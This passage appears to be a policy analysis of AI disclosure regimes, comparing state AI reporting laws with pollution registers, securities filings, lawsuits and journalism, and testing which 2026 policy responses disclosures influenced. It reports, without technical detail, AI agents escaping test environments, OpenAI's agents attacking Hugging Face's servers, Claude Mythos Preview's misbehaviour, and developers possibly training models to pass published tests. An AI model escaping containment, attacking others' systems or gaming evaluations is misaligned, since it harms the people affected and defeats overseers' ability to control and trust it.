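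That draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that it made an exception for laws on what happens at or after a model's deployment. Under this wording, a state could probably still require a report when a company releases a model. But it might lose its power to require information about internal use or about an agent that escapes during testing, the subjects on which outsiders have the fewest other sources.

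In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. A Fortune commentary, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), argues that Congress is wasting political capital on the dispute over state powers and should judge a bill by whether it improves oversight.

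Companies reasonably complain about duplication, since they could have to report one incident to three states under two deadlines, and other states may pass laws of their own. Congress could replace most of this duplicate reporting without overriding the states, because all three laws let officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if federal law also required independent audits.

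### What happened when factories had to report pollution

AI disclosure laws are too new to show whether compulsory disclosure makes companies safer, but the US Toxics Release Inventory has a much longer record. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size that make or use enough of a listed chemical must report each year how much they release into the air, water and land, and how much they send elsewhere for disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site, but the law does not require the factories to pollute less.

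Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries on the register throughout. Some evidence suggests that publication helped. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies on the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

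Disclosure cannot be credited with the whole fall. The register covered the entire country at once, so there was no comparable group of factories outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and governments were phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some factories may have switched to chemicals that were not on the list.

The reported fall may also overstate the real one. A factory that drops below the reporting threshold disappears from the figures, even if it still pollutes almost as much as before. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large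 reported drops in lead and nitric acid did not match the readings.

AI incident reports could have similar problems. A developer might record fewer critical safety incidents because it had better safeguards, looked less carefully, or decided that more events fell just short of the definition. Independent measurements exposed the problem with the lead figures, and the nearest equivalent for internal AI incidents would be an auditor who could search the company's logs.

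The register also names each factory, so investors, journalists and neighbours know which one to pressure. The states' yearly AI reports will leave out the names. Even if disclosure caused the whole fall in toxic releases, that would be poor evidence that anonymous totals can have the same effect.

### When published information changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. They concluded that information works through a cycle. People use it to make different choices, the organisation that disclosed it notices, and it then changes what it does. For this to happen:

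- People must care about the information and have a choice that it could affect.
- It must reach them when and where they make that choice, in a form they can understand and compare.
- The organisation must be able to see how people respond and have a reason to improve.
- Someone must check the information and punish organisations that conceal or distort it.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles fit these conditions well. Since 1998, inspectors have given restaurants a letter grade to display near the entrance. Customers see it just before deciding whether to eat there, and an owner who loses business knows why and can clean the kitchen.

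System cards are poorly suited to reducing public risks through customers' choices. Someone choosing an AI model usually cares about its price and abilities, and may see no personal benefit in a lower risk of a biological attack on strangers. The people in danger may never use the product, in which case they cannot threaten to stop buying it. A system card also comes out at release, when customers can use it to choose a model, but this is too late for anyone worried about months of internal use before release.

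The disclosures are also hard to compare. Diners can compare restaurants by their letter grades, but AI developers use different tests and describe their results in different ways. Illinois will require machine-readable risk summaries, which should be easier to collect, but they won't be comparable unless the companies also measure the same things.

A developer can respond to criticism of its model card by making the model safer, but it can also run fewer tests, describe the results more vaguely or train the model to do well on the published tests. The rules against false statements may discourage outright lies, but carefully worded omissions are harder to punish.

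Ordinary voters can still benefit from system cards if large business customers, insurers, journalists and regulators read them, because these readers have more expertise and more power over developers. A company that loses a government contract because of a poor safety result has a clear reason to improve. The same card would probably affect the company much less if only individual users read it. This is also the best argument for requiring every developer to report a standard set of facts, such as how often agents escaped their test environments and how long the company took to notice.

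### Securities filings

Publicly traded companies already have to disclose important risks to investors. Strauss and O'Reilly want developers to use the same filings to report serious AI failures. Investors can react quickly, as they did to the first pollution figures. A company that misleads them may face action from the financial regulator and lawsuits from shareholders.

The main test is whether the information is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The test protects shareholders' money, which can be very different from protecting the public. Repair costs of $2 million at the freight company would hardly matter to an investor in a developer with billions in revenue. The incident might matter more if it threatened a major contract or seemed likely to make regulators delay a product.

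In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material. The rule covered attacks on systems a company owns or uses. In the invented case, it could have required the freight company to disclose the attack without requiring the developer to do so, if the freight company was listed and the attack was important enough to its own investors. Private companies do not make these regular filings, but they still must not defraud people who buy their shares.

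### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence it would not have published, as happened with tobacco companies. If the freight company sued the developer for negligence, it could ask for logs, test results and messages from staff who had warned about the agent. The state AI laws do not let private parties sue for violations, but they leave other legal rights in place.

A lawsuit can reveal much more detail than a disclosure law, but only if somebody has suffered harm, knows who caused it and can afford to sue. Lawsuits also take years. The parties might settle before trial and agree to keep the evidence secret, or a judge might restrict access to trade secrets. A near miss would probably never reach court.

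Fear of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. A developer that publishes a worrying test result gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the danger. Staying silent could look worse if a catastrophe followed, but a company may expect that none will. A law requiring every developer to publish such results reduces this problem, because no company can avoid this legal risk by staying quiet.

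The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes it easier to obtain evidence about software. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The directive protects individuals rather than businesses, so it would not help the freight company. Courts must also protect trade secrets, so the injured person might see evidence that the public does not.

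## How have journalism and disclosure changed policy?

Few voters or lawmakers read system cards or court filings. Most of what they know about AI risk comes from the news, so it matters where journalists get their information and whether anything changes after they publish it.

### Who supplies AI news?

AI companies have for years supplied much of the information in news coverage of AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of articles about AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry announcements, initiatives and products, including running shoes and sex robots. About a third of the sources came from industry, and most of these were senior executives. Industry supplied almost twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government. The factsheet's publisher, the Reuters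 Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes the one-third figure as a share of articles in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* and as a share of individual sources in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

American newspapers also relied heavily on company sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 cited a politician or official, and only 8 cited an activist. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product being described, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake.

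Some of this difference probably comes from the choice of subject. A journalist writing about a promising medical tool will naturally call the people who built it, while one writing about police surveillance may call a civil liberties group. Journalists also raised objections of their own, so about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties were still mainly negative.

Company staff remained prominent in news coverage after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but called company insiders "experts". Barakat does not say how many articles she examined.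 Her percentage also measures something different from what the two earlier studies measured, so it does not show that newspapers have become more dependent on companies.

Despite this dependence, not all the coverage has been flattering. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 and found their reporting more critical than people had assumed.

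In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to classify the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% of those from China, India and the Middle East. But North American outlets were more negative in general, and 41% of their articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all were negative. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in the share of articles with a moral about caution fell from 15 percentage points to 5. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article about a dangerous AI system is negative partly because of the danger.

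Their results are relevant to David Sacks's claim that safety campaigners made Americans more pessimistic about AI than people in China. More negative press coverage in the US could also explain the difference, even without a campaign.

Reporting on how businesses use AI can be much more positive. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47% positive and 21% negative based on headlines and subheadings, and found trade publications more positive than national news outlets.

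A few companies also receive most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by Carma, a firm that sells media analysis, covers 12,000 articles published in 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, while Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. Frequent coverage does not necessarily mean that a company supplied the information, because some of those articles will be critical investigations.

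Piper and Pearman measured tone rather than sources, as did the Danish researchers, so the figures on whom journalists quote date from early 2024 or before. Tone is a poor substitute because a very critical story can still depend on the company for its facts, as when reporting on Claude Mythos Preview's misbehaviour relied on Anthropic's system card.

### Access and leaks

AI companies decide which journalists can interview their executives or try a model before its release. A reporter who angers a company could lose this access to a competitor. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* cites Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who has noticed a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, says newsrooms rarely check later whether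 a product worked.

Fear of losing access is only one possible reason for shallow coverage. Porto mainly blames speed, because companies constantly announce new products and newsrooms reward whatever is newest. In 2018, Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. An editor with one technology reporter and three product launches in a week may publish shallow stories without pressure from a company. Reporters also need access to put accusations to a company and hear its answer.

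Leaks let journalists bypass company press offices, but make them dependent on employees, who may know only part of the story or want to damage a rival inside the company. Firings such as OpenAI's in October 2026 can also scare off other sources.

Journalists depend least on either group when they can find evidence themselves, as Fortune did with the Mythos Preview draft and Information Age did with the government's messages about the Medicare breach. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of such delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

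### Licensing deals, owners and grants

Some publishers report on AI companies that also pay to use their articles, for example in a chatbot's answers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that the Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI that covers short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT.

Editors may go easy on a company that pays their employer. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, and Vox Media, which owns Vox, both signed deals with OpenAI in May 2024. Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements earlier that month, and the Journal later published the most detailed account of the October 2026 firings. These stories show that a deal does not rule out damaging coverage, but readers cannot tell from them whether an editor at either company has ever dropped a story or chosen not to assign one.

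The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, worries that chatbots will favour publishers that have deals with AI companies and shut out smaller ones. In late 2025, it asked four AI tools 100 news questions. The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, accounted for 27% of ChatGPT's citations of news publishers and 37% of Google Gemini's, so the deal is unlikely to be the main reason for its prominence.

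Lawsuits can bias coverage in the opposite direction. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones did the same in 2024. A publisher that hopes to win damages has a reason to welcome stories that make the defendant look bad. Outlets should therefore disclose a lawsuit as clearly as they would disclose a payment.

Owners have more direct power over editors than licensing partners do. *Media Capture* (2026), by MediaJustice, a group that campaigns on race and media ownership, argues that technology billionaires are buying up the outlets that ought to scrutinise them. It describes Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. David Ellison runs Paramount Skydance, and his father, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison, is paying for much of the deal. Oracle builds data centres for AI companies,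 which creates a conflict of interest. To show that this conflict had affected the news, researchers would need to compare CNN's AI coverage before and after the sale with that of similar broadcasters.

Philanthropists fund some AI journalism because specialist reporting is expensive and often unprofitable. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that has received money from Open Philanthropy, publishes Transformer. Transformer traced how much Build American AI spent recruiting its "grassroots" supporters. Without grants, there would probably be fewer such investigations.

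Critics can reasonably object that donors who fear an AI catastrophe will choose reporters who share that fear, leaving fewer people to cover subjects such as bias and working conditions. Donors who sell no AI have less to gain financially from the coverage than a developer does, but they may have strong views on what the law should say. Newsrooms can forbid donors to choose or review stories, which protects each article but does not stop donors from influencing which subjects have a reporter.

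### A test for influence

Officials often act after a disclosure, but some of them would have acted anyway. A disclosure probably influenced a decision if it meets three conditions:

1. It became public before the decision.
2. The people who made the decision cited it.
3. Other causes do not explain the decision as well.

Vox's reporting appears to have led OpenAI to drop its restrictive exit agreements. Vox published the terms, Altman responded publicly, and OpenAI changed its exit papers soon afterwards. It is hard to think of another reason for the company to act that month.

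The second condition can mislead in both directions. Politicians sometimes cite a well-known scandal to justify policies they already wanted, and officials don't always say what changed their minds. The third condition therefore matters most, though it also requires the most judgement.

The table shows how the test applies to official responses that people have linked to the AI incidents of summer 2026, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

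| Response | Did the disclosure come first? | Who cited it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate investigation of OpenAI | Yes | The senator in charge | Warnings from AI researchers that week, and his existing distrust of technology companies |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | No, according to Axios | Unclear | The agency's earlier interest in chatbot safety |
| New York City Council hearing | Yes | A witness | AI bills before the council |
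| White House Accord | Yes | Unclear | Companies' preference for voluntary rules |
| AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | No, or too late to matter | Nobody | Earlier campaigns and the 2025 California Report |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Yes | The attorney general | None that explains it as well |

### Investigations and hearings

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 10 that a Republican-led Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had accepted responsibility seven weeks earlier, but Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning about human extinction, only two days before the report. In his letter to Altman, Senator Josh Hawley mentioned that more experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI". The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*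 also linked the investigation to Coxon's warning and a bipartisan backlash against frontier models.

The attack gave Hawley something to investigate, and the researchers' warnings probably affected when he announced the investigation. He has long criticised large technology companies, so he may have needed little persuading. But he could not have investigated the breach if it had stayed secret, so the case that disclosure influenced him is fairly strong.

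By September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also examining safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported that the FTC had already demanded information from seven companies in September 2025, in a separate inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers. The attack may still have changed what investigators asked in 2026. Finding out would require comparing their demands for information before and after July 21, when OpenAI accepted responsibility.

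Coxon brought up the attack at the New York City Council's hearing in October. According to The Korea Times, he predicted that something similar would probably happen again, "except the AIs will be much more capable". The attack clearly entered the debate, but it may not have changed any lawmaker's vote. The hearing did make company representatives answer questions in public.

Koch and his co-authors report that members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents and that the company was "refusing to tell" them. A company does not have to answer an ordinary letter from a legislator, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

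### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. One of its four commitments is that each company will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Koch and his co-authors describe the accord as the administration's answer to growing fears about AI. It came after months of disclosures about escaped agents, so it is plausible that the disclosures had some influence. But the companies also had reason to want a voluntary agreement, because it could weaken the demand for a law. The disclosures may explain why the government felt it had to act, but the interests of the companies and the White House better explain why it chose a voluntary agreement.

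Six companies can sign a voluntary agreement in an afternoon, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law, and the technology could change a great deal in that time. If the agreement is public, journalists and employees can also compare it with each company's conduct.

Critics made that comparison almost immediately. OpenAI fired the three safety researchers two days after its president signed the accord, which did little to build confidence that companies would police themselves. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that safety campaigners and some Democratic lawmakers had already criticized the accord for containing nothing enforceable.

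It is hard to tell whether the accord has changed what companies do, because OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators before it existed. The other four signatories are a better test. If they give outside evaluators substantial access during 2027 and cite the accord when they do, the accord will deserve some of the credit.

### Binding law

The 2026 incidents did not produce the state laws on frontier AI. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025. Illinois completed its law in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but most of the work came earlier because both chambers had to approve the bill before the governor could sign it.

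Earlier disclosures may have helped California pass whistleblower protections for AI workers. The protections became law more than a year after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements and employees published the Right to Warn letter. In between, the California Report recommended such protections. The state might have passed them even without the disclosures, which did not stop Governor Newsom from vetoing SB 1047 less than four months after the letter.

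In Congress, the clearest link is between the disclosures about OpenAI's exit agreements and Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements in 2024 and introduced the bill in 2025. He has championed whistleblowers for decades, but the disclosures help explain why he wrote a bill specifically for AI workers. The bill was still pending in November 2026.

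The summer's incidents led to more ambitious proposals. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause the development of advanced AI. Around the end of that month, Representative Ro Khanna said he wanted at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself, and Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a public charter. These proposals are good evidence of alarm in Congress, but none had yet become law. A single member can introduce a bill, and all four members belonged to or voted with the party then in the minority.

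The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI is so far the best example of disclosure leading to legal action. The state had to know about the Hugging Face attack to sue over it, and the complaint quotes current and former employees. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change its practices. The order would not bind other developers, but they might make the same changes to avoid being sued.

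### Does pressure on companies work?

Companies can change their conduct much faster than legislators can change the law. Rob Wiblin thinks this makes outside pressure especially valuable. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk. He calls the record of employees, journalists and other critics who have held AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it". He attributes this to the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear of losing staff who come to see them as "the bad guys".

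Several cases support him. OpenAI retreated on its exit agreements, and its president cancelled a political donation after employees objected. When critics attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to revise part of the text. In each case, the company or its president responded to a specific complaint, and fear of upsetting staff is a believable motive.

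Wiblin doesn't consider the Anthropic case a complete success because the promised changes would still not give states the power to halt a dangerous model, which he considers the most important power in AI regulation. Amodei's November principles went further by allowing states to pass stricter laws than the federal minimum. This changed only the company's stated position, and Congress still has to decide whether to make it law.

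Other demands have achieved much less. After complaints in spring 2025 about late and missing system cards, xAI still released Grok 4 without a safety report that summer, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro without its own card in 2026. xAI did publish safety documentation for Grok 4.1, so criticism may have had some effect there. The fired researchers' open letter did not persuade OpenAI to withdraw its accusation.

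Warnings inside companies can fail as well. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face attack, but the company built better monitors only afterward. Publicity may have sped up the change, but a company that discovers hundreds of its agents attacking someone else's servers has a strong reason to improve its monitoring even if nobody outside finds out. The change therefore fails the test's third condition, and Wiblin's side cannot claim much credit for it.

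The successes mostly involved demands that companies could easily meet. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so promising not to do so was a small concession. Redrafting a clause in a bill is also a small concession for Anthropic. A demand to delay a profitable model or publish details of internal use is much harder to meet, and employees who own equity may be less eager to support it.

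The effort was also greater for some people than for others. Kokotajlo risked his equity, and Coxon gave up his job. Investigations can take reporters months, and newsrooms or donors have to pay for that time. If more people follow Wiblin's advice, each campaign may also achieve less, because earlier critics have already won the easiest concessions.

Wiblin's claim is plausible for narrow, inexpensive demands, but he has an interest in encouraging people to do this work, and successes are easier to remember than letters a company ignored. A fairer count would cover every public demand that employees, journalists and campaigners made of the main developers in a given year. Researchers would record how expensive each demand was before looking at the outcome, then check whether the company met it within six months and was still keeping to the change a year later.
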